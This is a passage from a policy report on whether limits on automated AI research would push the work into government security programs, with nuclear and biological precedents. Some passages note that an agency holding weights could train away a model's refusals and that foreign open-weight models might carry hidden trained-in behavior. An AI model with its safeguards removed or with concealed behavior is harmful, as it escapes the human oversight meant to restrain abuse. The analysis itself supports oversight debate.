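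The engineers would also remember what they had learned. Suppose the AI agents tried 1,000 ideas for training and found that 20 worked. Engineers who later joined a commercial project would know which 20 to test, and could test them without an AI system directing the experiments. Secrecy law would forbid them to reveal the classified findings, but an outsider would struggle to prove that a good guess came from a secret project. Congress could ban commercial use of the project's models, code and methods, and require project staff to wait before returning to similar work. Without such rules, companies that accepted the contract could gain an advantage over those that refused, which would make the next contract harder to refuse.

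### Public evidence of research under contract

Most of what is publicly known about frontier developers' defense work concerns the use or adaptation of their models. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Each company agreed to build prototypes for up to $200 million, with uses ranging from logistics to warfighting. These prototypes became the basis of tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

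Building a prototype involves more than selling a subscription. Biddle quotes a Cambridge researcher as saying that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Claude Gov and the "military-tuned" models that Vincent mentions also involve changes to commercial models. None of this work requires AI systems to design the next general-purpose model, and these sources do not report that any agency has paid for that.

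Each of these agreements is worth at most $200 million, one-fiftieth of Belfield's low estimate of $10 billion for a future frontier training run. They could not pay for a series of new frontier models, but they could pay for a great deal of research into methods, since Anthropic's agents used only about $18,000 of computing in their trial on supervising stronger models.

The Pentagon has openly funded the automation of AI research before. In 2016 its research agency, DARPA, announced Data-Driven Discovery of Models, a program to create software that would build machine-learning models for people with no training in data science. Those models were meant to analyze particular datasets and posed no obvious danger of escaping control. But the program shows that a defense agency can hire outside researchers to automate part of their own field, even when no ban is pushing that work into defense.

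The evidence on current contracts has large gaps. The Pentagon redacted many of the pages that The Intercept obtained, and when Biddle wrote, it had released only OpenAI's contract for work on classified networks. An agreement to automate the training of successor models could be described as generally as the others, as a prototype to "improve military advantage", with the details blacked out.

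## Whether a government could run automated AI research without the companies

If companies refuse defense contracts, or Congress forbids them to accept, a security agency that wants automated AI research has to do it alone. In the earlier example, a ban led such an agency to start its own program only if it could build the capability cheaply enough. Building it would probably be expensive for the US government in 2026, which has some of the computing power it would need, few of the people, and no publicly known frontier model of its own. It would become easier as AI systems took over more of the research.

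### Computing power

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The company figures below are Epoch's estimates. The government figures are rough conversions from the number of chips and their advertised speeds.

| Machine | Operator | Status in 2026 | H100 equivalents |
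|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Meta | Running | 760,000 (late May) |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | Running | 690,000 (late March) |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, for nuclear weapons work | Running | 44,000 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Running | 10,000 |
| Equinox | Argonne National Laboratory | Due in 2026 | 25,000 |
| Solstice | Argonne National Laboratory | In development | 250,000 |

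El Capitan therefore had about 6 percent of the computing power of the largest company site in May. The company sites have grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), New Carlisle could draw about 1,037 megawatts by November, more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

Lux, the government's newest large AI machine, has just over 4,000 chips, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the laboratory's director predicted Lux would have three times El Capitan's AI performance, but by the chips' advertised speeds, El Capitan has about four times Lux's computing capacity.

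Solstice would be a much bigger step. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* promises 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, but Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* describes the machine as still in early development. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, finds it unclear who is paying for it or where it will be located. The computing power of the largest company site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued and Solstice opened in May 2027, Solstice would have about a tenth of the leading site's computing power.

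Governments and universities led this field until recently. The private share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year and public capacity 1.8-fold, so the ratio of private to public capacity grew by half every year.

Still, an agency using the government's machines could exceed the limits that Congress might set for companies long before it could match the companies' best models. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause private work at 10^25 operations, which Lux could perform in about two weeks at 40 percent of its advertised training speed. A run a hundred times larger would take Lux four years, but Solstice could finish it in about two months. The agency would first have to take the machines away from the scientists and weapons designers who use them now.

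An agency could also rent or requisition computing power from businesses that do not train frontier models. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, and estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. Amazon and Oracle rent out much of theirs. The government already depends on outside suppliers for Lux, which uses AMD chips and Oracle's cloud infrastructure (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2025). A ban on automated successor training would not stop these businesses from selling chips or renting out servers unless Congress wrote it to do so.

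### Money

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission started with $5 billion (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). Companies' capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 200 times as much. The Genesis money also has to cover a wide range of science, with 297 projects in the first year (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). The program's leader, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

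Congress could afford far more. The US defense budget is around $1 trillion a year, so even Belfield's high estimate of $100 billion for a future training run would take a tenth of it. But a program of that size would be hard to hide. American intelligence agencies requested about $100 billion for all their work in fiscal year 2025. A secret AI program costing about $50 billion would need a large budget increase or deep cuts elsewhere, and members of Congress would notice either one. A smaller program that only looked for better training methods could fit inside an existing classified budget.

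### Researchers

The federal government would struggle to hire the staff even if it had enough money for computers. Its main pay scale stops just under $200,000 a year, while OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal. The national laboratories are more flexible on pay because contractors employ their staff, but they still pay far less than OpenAI.

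An agency might need only a few hundred specialists, since DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, listed about 200 authors on its 2025 paper describing the R1 model. But many of the agency's specialists would have to know how to train a frontier model, and most people with recent experience work for a handful of companies. A ban would free some of these people, but others would move to work their employers could still lawfully do, such as building products on existing models.

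Security clearances would reduce the pool of researchers further, since the US government reserves them for citizens with few exceptions. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that in 2022 about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China and 37 percent in the United States. Some of those with Chinese degrees have since become US citizens, but many others would be ineligible for clearance. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some of the people who created and maintain Anthropic's Mythos-class models are foreign nationals. The Commerce Department soon exempted such employees from its June restriction on Mythos 5, but such an exception would be much harder to make in a classified program.

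### A model to start from

An agency automating AI research needs a model good enough to do the research. It already runs commercial models on its own networks, but to train a successor from one, it would need the weights in a form it could alter, and would benefit from the company's training code, data and test problems. Without these, it could still use the commercial model to write new code and run experiments, unless the model refused. The version that Anthropic released in June restricted requests about "AI improvement" rather strictly, according to Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*. The company might leave that restriction out of a government version, and an agency that held the weights could probably remove it with further training.

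A government could download open-weight models, alter them and run them on a classified network without the developer's permission. These models trail the best commercial models by months, and probably trail the models that companies keep for internal use by more. The strongest ones are Chinese, so an American agency would worry that the developer had trained hidden behavior into them. It could use a weaker American model instead. Open-weight models would improve even if American research stopped, because a ban on American companies would not stop Chinese developers from releasing better ones.

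The government's own models are the weakest of these options at present. The Genesis Mission's ModCon consortium builds AI models, data systems and software for coordinating large numbers of AI agents. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, its work also includes reasoning models and systems that continue to learn. An automated research program could use all of these, but the consortium designs them for science, and a good model of a fusion reactor would not help design a language model.

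### What a president could seize

A government could get all these inputs at once by taking over a frontier developer. In the United States, a president who tried this without authorization from Congress would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman lacked the power to do so. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had rejected such a power when it wrote a labor law in 1947.

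Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion is now the usual guide to such disputes. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's approval and weakest when he acts against its will. If Congress banned automated successor training and refused to create a state program, a president who seized a company to continue the research would be in the weakest position. But *Youngstown* does not limit what Congress can authorize. In 1917, President Wilson took over the railroads under a law that Congress had passed the year before.

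The Defense Production Act would not give the government enough power to replace the companies. The original 1950 version let the president requisition property, but that power ended in 1953. The president can still require companies to put defense orders first. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, however, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without significantly disrupting that market. The president would have to make these findings about advanced chips before the government could monopolize them in the way Hastings-Woodhouse describes. The power to prioritize orders excludes "contracts of employment", so a president could not use it to make researchers work for the state.

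The Selective Service Act of 1948 comes closer to allowing seizure. It lets the president order goods that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces. If a company refuses to fill the order, he can seize its plant and run it. The law covers "articles or materials", which describes artillery shells better than research. A government lawyer could argue that a trained model is an article and a data center is a plant. But Congress would still have to authorize the purchase first, and the staff could leave.

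The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay just compensation, usually the market value, when it takes private property. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses at a mine it had controlled for only a few months. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) established that trade secrets can count as property, so the government would probably owe compensation even if it copied a company's weights without seizing its buildings.

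Buying out the owners of the largest AI companies could cost $14 trillion, or about two years of federal spending, based on Senator Sanders's office, which expects half of the companies' stock to be worth $7 trillion. Buying one developer would cost much less. Sanders's proposed tax, payable in shares, would avoid paying the owners, but the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, sees clear legal concerns with it.

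A ban could make a takeover cheaper by reducing the company's market value beforehand. The owners would argue that the government cannot lower a property's price and then buy it at that price, and courts do usually ignore a fall in value that the government's own project has caused. Courts might treat a genuine safety law differently, especially if Congress had passed it years before anyone proposed a takeover.

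These legal protections might not stop an agency from keeping copies of an AI company's work. Truman held the steel mills for eight weeks before giving them back. In that time, an agency could copy a company's weights, code and research records. A court could order the agency to return the company and delete the copies, but the judge might not be able to check whether it had deleted those on a classified network.

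### When AI replaces the staff

The economist Tyler Cowen, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, wrote in June 2026 that the US government could not nationalize the AI companies and then run them effectively. This was one of several limits on the government's power over the companies that he listed after the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. He did not explain why the government couldn't run them effectively, but elsewhere in the list he mentioned how many of their best people are foreign. He also wrote that the government needs the companies to stay in business and keep ahead of China, and that it wants to use access to their models as a tool of foreign policy.

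Andrew Curran, who comments on AI, replied that automated researchers would remove the need for staff. If they did, the government could take over a company without worrying about which employees would resign, qualify for a security clearance or expect $1.5 million in stock. Andreas Kirsch, a machine learning researcher, then warned that nobody would be left to object or blow the whistle.

Curran's prediction had not come true by late 2026, when people still directed the research at Anthropic. But even partial automation would help a small state team. If Cotra is right that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, 100 people with the same tools could do the work of 1,000 without them.

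The square-root relation from Cotra's model gives a rough idea of how far this could go. Compare a state program with a company that has 1,000 researchers and no AI assistance. Let *L* be the state's research labor and *C* its computing power, each as a share of the company's. The state's progress relative to the company's is then √(*L* × *C*). The following figures are illustrative and give the state 40 researchers and a quarter of the company's computing power:

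| Work that AI lets one researcher do | *L* | *C* | Speed relative to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| That of 1 unaided person | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| That of 25 unaided people | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| That of 100 unaided people | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

The last row is too optimistic because the AI agents would use some of the computing power that the experiments need. It also holds only if labor can fully make up for a shortage of chips and the state has an AI system as good as the company's. But the direction is right, because computing power becomes the scarcer input as AI replaces researchers, and a government can buy that openly from chipmakers and cloud companies without persuading anyone to leave a frontier developer.

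Kirsch's warning is relevant to *k*, the relative harm of state work. Employees can restrain a program by refusing to take part. In 2018, after thousands of Google workers protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage, the company decided not to renew the contract. Employees can also report abuses, but a report becomes less likely as the staff shrinks. Suppose each person who knows of an abuse has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is above 99 percent with 500 such people, but just under 10 percent with 10. These numbers are only suggestive, because real colleagues influence one another. A security agency could also choose its last 10 employees for their loyalty, which would make a report even less likely.

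A private company that automated its research could also lose its human objectors, though it would still have customers, investors and competitors with some reason to ask questions. An AI system might refuse an abusive order, as Anthropic's model refused some research requests, but whoever controlled its training could remove that refusal.

The effect of a ban therefore depends on when it begins. If Congress stopped companies from training successor models while AI still needed hundreds of skilled people to direct it, an agency working alone would have the last legal model but lack most of the people needed to improve on it. It would also stop getting better models from companies. Some displaced researchers might join, but the program would probably move slowly for years unless the government spent heavily or took over a developer.

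If the ban began only after companies had built a model that could direct the research itself, the last legal model would do the work of the research staff the government lacked. An agency that had a copy, or could get one, could then continue without the companies if it also had chips, electricity and a small group of trusted people. A late ban would therefore be more likely than an early one to leave a state program that carried on the work.

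## What happened to nuclear and biological work that civilian rules did not reach

Governments have run dangerous research outside civilian safety rules, especially on nuclear weapons and pathogens. The relevant questions for each case are whom the rule covered, whether it exempted the state, whether it caused any work to move, and whether anyone later closed the gap. Work that an exempt state was already doing belongs in *s*, and only work that the rule pushed into a security agency belongs in *d*. Exemptions were common, but rules rarely caused work to move.

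### A state monopoly, then licenses for companies

The US Army began building the first atomic bombs in 1942, and no outside agency checked the safety of the work. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the bomb plants to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and gave the federal government a monopoly over reactors, production plants and technical information. In effect, the Act banned private nuclear work and fully exempted the state. The ban displaced no private work, because the state had created the field and no private industry existed. Companies such as Union Carbide ran the government's plants under contract, as they had during the war.

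The commission had to produce weapons and do so safely. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer 2009), a history written for the board that now oversees the plants, reports that production took priority. The commission was free to ignore the advice of its expert panels. In 1948 one panel warned that if the plants kept putting contaminated waste into tanks, burial grounds and the sea for decades, the practice would present "the gravest of problems".

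In 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly so that companies could build nuclear power stations. Each private reactor needed a license, but the government's weapons plants did not. The difference mattered little at first, since the same experts reviewed both kinds of reactor case by case and had few written standards for either. Over time, licensing forced the commission to treat companies more strictly. It had to write standards it could defend in public, hire staff to process applications, and hold hearings where opponents could challenge a reactor. By the early 1970s, citizens' groups were using those hearings to delay construction.

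Nobody could demand such a hearing about a weapons plant. The commission wrote its safety orders into contracts, and Offenhauer reports that contractors tended to treat them as goals to reach eventually. The commission could in theory cancel a contract, but it depended on the contractors for its plutonium. Its reactor safety committee accepted remote sites and filters in place of concrete containment structures at large military reactors, but later called for containment at commercial reactors.

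Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it thought one agency should not both promote and regulate an industry. It created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to oversee the safety of commercial reactors. But it left the weapons plants under agencies that both ran them and regulated their safety, first the Energy Research and Development Administration and then, from 1977, the Department of Energy.

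There is no known case of a company's work moving to a weapons plant to escape licensing. The closest test came in 1977, when President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, because he feared it would help other countries build bombs. The government was still reprocessing fuel for its own weapons at Savannah River in South Carolina, so it had an exempt program with the right skills. Yet the private work stopped, and the power companies stored their used fuel. In the early 1980s the Energy Department considered extracting plutonium for weapons from that fuel, but it did so because of President Reagan's arms buildup, and Congress soon banned the practice. An exempt agency may therefore leave restricted work alone if it doesn't need the product.

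### Hanford and Rocky Flats

Hanford, in Washington State, was the largest of the original weapons sites, about half the size of Rhode Island. Its nine reactors and five reprocessing plants produced 64 metric tons of plutonium over 40 years. A federally funded study later estimated that Hanford released roughly 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air between 1944 and 1947. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station released about 15 curies. People living downwind of Hanford learned the extent of the releases only in 1986, when the Energy Department made public some 19,000 pages of old records.

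The licensing exemption cannot explain those early releases, because there was no licensing until 1954. Wartime haste and poor filters are better explanations. Hanford's waste is stronger evidence against the exemption, since it accumulated while the rules for companies were becoming stricter. The site stored about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, and the Energy Department has long listed 67 of them as known or suspected leakers. *Energy Department Reclassifies High Level Waste to Avoid Cleanup*, by the environmental group NRDC, puts the total for all US weapons plants at about 100 million gallons of high-level waste.

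Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. A fire there in 1957 burned through the filters and let plutonium escape. In June 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the government-owned plant. Working on nuclear weapons for the government did not protect Rockwell, the contractor, from prosecution. The company pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. The Energy Department was also at fault for storing mixed radioactive and chemical residues at Rocky Flats without the necessary permit, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1991).

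These figures are weak evidence for a high value of *k*, the relative harm of state work, because they compare weapons plants with power stations, and separating plutonium is dirtier than generating electricity. The only private reprocessing plant that ever operated in the United States, at West Valley in New York, was licensed, but it still left some 600,000 gallons of high-level waste for the public to clean up after running for just six years, until 1972.

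The Navy's reactors also belonged to the state and were outside commercial licensing, but Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the program, insisted on written standards, training and rigorous testing. Offenhauer describes how the commission followed the Navy's lead when it wrote rules for companies. An exempt program can therefore be safer than the private industry of its day if the person in charge cares enough about safety. The weapons plants had the same legal freedom but used it differently, and no outsider could make them change.

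### How outsiders gained some control

In 1983 the Energy Department admitted that Y-12, a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had released about two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. When environmental groups sued, the department argued that the federal hazardous waste law did not apply to work under the Atomic Energy Act, and that complying might reveal secrets.

In February 1984, the Department of Justice (1984) concluded that a state could not veto a weapons plant by refusing it a permit under a waste rule that conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act. Two months later, a federal judge in Tennessee ruled in the lawsuit that the waste law applied to Y-12 where it was consistent with the Atomic Energy Act, and that the plant had discharged pollutants without the permits required by the water pollution law, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Legal Envtl. Assistance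 Found. v. Hodel* (1984). The government did not appeal.

The decision opened the plants to outside regulators, but only for part of their waste. Much of the waste mixed radioactive material with ordinary toxic chemicals. Under a 1987 rule described in Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, the Environmental Protection Agency and the states would regulate the chemicals, while the department that had produced the waste would continue to regulate the radioactive part under the Atomic Energy Act.

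Congress took up nuclear safety in 1988, after the Chernobyl disaster and a series of revelations about the weapons plants. Some lawmakers wanted a strong regulator, but opponents objected that costly delays in the name of safety would amount to "unilateral disarmament". As a compromise, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has five expert members. The board can investigate, issue subpoenas and hold public hearings, but it cannot fine anyone or close a plant. The energy secretary must respond to its recommendations but does not have to accept them.

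The Board's power to make recommendations proved stronger than it sounds. Offenhauer found that in the Board's first two decades, successive secretaries accepted every formal recommendation and drew up a plan to carry it out. This finding comes from a history that the Board commissioned, and it covers only what the secretaries promised to do. Their plans could take many years to complete. Still, a secretary who refused would have had to give reasons for overruling recognized experts on nuclear safety.

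In the last dispute, Ohio sued over pollution at Fernald, a uranium plant near Cincinnati, and sought to fine the Energy Department. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that states could seek fines to make a federal agency obey a court order, but not to punish it for past violations, because Congress had not clearly given up the government's immunity. Within six months, Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which allowed fines for past violations of the hazardous waste law and added federal agencies to that law's definition of "person". Congress did not change the water pollution law, so the ruling still protected agencies from such fines under it.

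Getting this far had taken 38 years from the first licensing law, and the Energy Department still regulated most of the radioactive hazards itself. The timing is also discouraging, because outsiders gained most of their power when the state had least need of new weapons. Safety problems had shut all the major production plants by 1989, and by 1992 the Cold War was over and the government had given up plans to restart production. Supporters of limits on AI would probably want outside control of a state program in the opposite situation, during a race.

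### The DNA rules and a trip to Porton Down

The early rules on genetic engineering restricted publicly funded scientists but not companies. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. On June 23, 1976, the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines for its own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH 1976). An interagency committee later persuaded the other federal agencies involved in such research to adopt them, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

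Private companies could ignore the recombinant DNA guidelines. A federal explainer, *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, acknowledged that no existing law let the government impose them on a laboratory that took no federal money for the work. Instead, the government offered companies that certified their compliance the option of having their patent applications processed faster.

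The guidelines did move at least one experiment. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist, wanted bacteria to make human insulin, but the American rules required very strict containment for work with human genes. *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (The Harvard Crimson, 1978) reported that he took his team to Britain in 1978, where the rules were looser. In *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA*, Gilbert recalls that they worked at Porton Down, the "germ warfare establishment", because it had highest-containment laboratories. The scientists changed all their clothes and showered on the way in and out, and had gas masks in case the staff had to sterilize the building. After a month the experiment had failed, apparently because stray DNA had contaminated a tube.

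Gilbert's insulin work is the clearest case here of a safety rule moving research into a military building, but it is not displacement as this report uses the term. The work came from a university instead of a company, Gilbert's team remained in charge, and the British military did not want the insulin. The team used the building for its containment. According to EMBO, the European molecular biology organization, the biologist Ken Murray used Porton Down for a similar reason. He put a tumor virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice to find out how dangerous such experiments were.

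The guidelines may also have helped Genentech, a California start-up that announced in September 1978 that it had made human insulin in bacteria. Genentech had built the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, which avoided the strictest containment requirements, though the guidelines would not have bound the company in any case. Its success suggests that a rule can change which method is used or who succeeds first without sending any work to the state.

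Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered private laboratories, but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted its own ordinance, which also applied to companies. Elsewhere, most companies said they followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily. The NIH relaxed the guidelines considerably over the next few years as experiments like Murray's found less danger than many scientists had feared, so it mattered less that some private laboratories still had no binding rules.

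### A germ weapons program that grew under a treaty

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon ended the American government's own program to develop germ weapons. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years in front of journalists. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which extended the ban to every country that joined. The convention had no exemption for armies, but it allowed defensive research and required no inspections.

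The Soviet Union expanded its own program at about the same time. Its best-known part was Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organization that made medicines and vaccines and secretly worked for the military. In *Biohazard*, Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy director before he defected in 1992, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. Biopreparat had about 32,000 employees, more than half of the program's staff. Their projects included strains of anthrax and plague that resisted antibiotics.

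Alibek dates the expansion from Moscow's endorsement of the treaty in 1972, which makes it look like a response to the ban. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision between 1969 and 1971, before anyone signed, and traces the program itself to 1928. Neither author could consult the official papers, which are still secret, and Zilinskas relies heavily on interviews with scientists too junior to attend the meetings. But he gives reasons for the decision that did not depend on the treaty.

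One motive for the Soviet biological weapons program was to get money for science. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, knew that Soviet genetics had fallen far behind the West. He reportedly complained that the Communist Party would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is unsure that the quotation is genuine, but most of the scientists he and a colleague interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had done the most to persuade the leadership to back the program. The generals also wanted to match any new American technology, and saw possible uses for improved germs in a war with the United States or China.

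Soviet officials also seem to have doubted that Nixon meant what he said. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the program, probably argued that the Pentagon had just moved its germ research into private companies and universities. That would have been the reverse of the displacement this report examines, with state work moving into private hands, but the claim was false. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. Until mid-1971, a deception operation fed Soviet spies hints that the United States had kept a secret offensive program, although no known Politburo document mentions those hints.

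Belrose predicted that countries outside an AI pause would rush to get ahead of those inside it. The Soviet case offers little support for that prediction if the officials who approved the program thought the Americans were still competing, because they would have been trying to keep up. But some intelligence chiefs must have known that the American program had ended, and Zilinskas thinks the new weapons appealed partly because no adversary would know of them or be able to defend against them. Such a secret is more valuable when a rival holds back, so American restraint could have made the Soviet program somewhat larger, even if it did not cause it.

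The Biological Weapons Convention bound the Soviet state, but the Soviet Union broke it and kept the violation secret for years. At Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute in Siberia, only about 30 of the 4,200 staff had clearance to know the work's offensive purpose, though one senior scientist later doubted that the others could have failed to guess it. Western governments suspected a violation, but they got their first detailed account in 1989, when the director of another institute defected. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but Russia has denied it again under Vladimir Putin.

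### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak in the south of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, had already tested the program's secrecy in the spring of 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB confiscated the hospital records, so no independent scientist could check this explanation for 13 years.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the outbreak from gravestones, autopsy notes, a list of families who received compensation, and interviews with relatives. It identifies 66 people who died and 11 who survived, and maps where 66 of these 77 people probably were in the daytime. Sixty of those locations were in a strip about four kilometers long that began at a military microbiology facility. Sheep and cattle died in villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.

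The researchers dated the exposure using five patients who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes inside it, starting on Monday, April 2. From then until the first illnesses, the wind blew along the line of the deaths only on that Monday. The evidence left little doubt that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military facility.

The deaths are evidence about *k*. They cannot be attributed to work that a civilian rule displaced, because the laboratory belonged to the army's older program. An accident at a civilian laboratory might have killed as many people, but its owners would have found it much harder to seize the medical records and send doctors and police after the wrong cause. Workers washed buildings and trees, and police shot stray dogs and burned uninspected meat. Officials did distribute antibiotics and vaccinate tens of thousands of people,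 which would have helped against anthrax from any source.

### What counts as defensive research

The United States kept a defensive program after 1969, as the treaty allowed. In September 2001, Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, revealed three secret projects within it:

- The CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse, because it feared that other countries were trying to buy the real thing.
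- The Pentagon assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from ordinary commercial parts, and ran it with harmless microbes, to see how easily terrorists could do the same.
- The Pentagon planned to make an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had engineered, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

The treaty does not define "defensive", so the agencies' own lawyers decided what it meant. They approved the bomb tests and the anthrax plan. After the CIA finished its tests in 2000, some officials argued that the tests had broken the treaty, since a bomb was a bomb whatever its purpose, but the CIA maintained that they were legal. Former officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon had not informed the White House about the factory and that nobody had briefed President Clinton on the projects. Brugger (2001) reports in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons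 Research Muted* that a Pentagon spokeswoman insisted all the work had gone through thorough consultation and legal review.

James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, called the research "foolish, but not illegal". He objected to the secrecy, because other countries would assume the worst about anything they discovered. A European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it easier for others to pass off their own work as defense. That July, partly to keep projects like these secret, the United States had rejected a draft agreement that would have opened such sites to international inspectors, and the treaty still has no inspections.

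Civilian rules did not move this research to the state. Agencies interpreted a permitted purpose broadly, and a limit on AI could leave the same opening. If the limit allowed defensive work, an agency could train a self-improving system of its own to learn what a rival's might do. A contractor could do much of this work, too. The CIA tested its bomb at Battelle, a private research organization in Ohio.

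### The pause on gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, virologists alter viruses to learn which changes would make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. In October 2014 the Obama administration paused all federal funding for new work of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS. It asked privately funded researchers to stop as well, but they were free to refuse. The NIH halted 21 projects and later let 10 of them continue. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with reviews of individual projects, which again covered only research it funded.

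The pause was thus the opposite of the AI limits that Congress has considered, which mostly restrict companies and may leave the state free. If restricted research always moved to whoever was still allowed to do it, private laboratories should have taken over the halted projects, but there is no clear evidence that they did. The work was expensive, needed special laboratories and had little commercial value, so few private funders would have wanted it. Three years is also a short time to move a research program that might soon regain its funding.

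An NIH grant that paid for work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, began in June 2014, four months before the pause. The pause was therefore not the reason the work took place there, though critics have since cited the grant to argue that the pause pushed dangerous virology abroad.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and some other countries, and a pause in funding elsewhere until officials had written a new policy. He also told officials to draft a strategy for limiting and tracking such research in the United States when it received no federal money, and to propose new laws if they lacked the authority. The government was still working out how to oversee private laboratories nearly 49 years after the first DNA guidelines.

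AI limits enforced through research grants would affect companies even less. The NIH paid for most of the genetic engineering that its guidelines covered, whereas frontier developers get their money from investors and customers.

### Why the precedents say little about displacement

No security agency in these cases took over research that companies had to stop. The closest example was one month of university research at Porton Down. Nuclear weapons and Biopreparat are examples of exemption or cheating, so they do not prove that limits drive work into secret programs.

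The nuclear and biological cases do not show that *d* is zero for AI. Governments created the nuclear and germ weapons programs, so companies had little work for a rule to displace. The Soviet Union had no private biotechnology companies. In AI, companies lead and the state buys from them, so a ban would take away a supplier, which none of the nuclear or biological rules did. But moving the work into the state could also be harder for AI. An exempt nuclear agency already had its own plants and staff, whereas an American agency in 2026 would have to assemble most of an AI program first.

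Displacement could also have happened without anyone discovering it. Outsiders knew little about Biopreparat until its staff began to defect, and a smaller program with a few dozen loyal employees might have stayed hidden. The history is better evidence of what exempt programs do than of how they grow. Without outside checks, the weapons plants put production ahead of safety for decades, and the Soviet army hid the cause of a fatal accident from the people harmed by the accident.

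| Rule | Whom it bound | Was the state exempt? | Did it move work? | Was the gap later closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Everyone outside the government | Yes, it had a monopoly | No, there was no private industry | Congress let companies in from 1954 |
| Reactor licensing, 1954 | Private reactor owners | Yes, for weapons plants | No known case | Partly, between 1984 and 1992 |
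| Deferral of commercial reprocessing, 1977 | Companies | Yes, for weapons work | No, power companies stored their fuel | Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981 |
| DNA guidelines, 1976 | NIH laboratories, grantees and contractors | Other agencies were, at first | Yes, one university experiment went to Porton Down | Agencies adopted them; most companies complied voluntarily |
| Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | The US germ weapons program | Only for defensive research | No, despite Soviet suspicions | The 1972 treaty extended the ban to other states |
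| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Governments that joined | Only for defensive research | Probably not; the Soviet decision came first | No, it still has no inspections |
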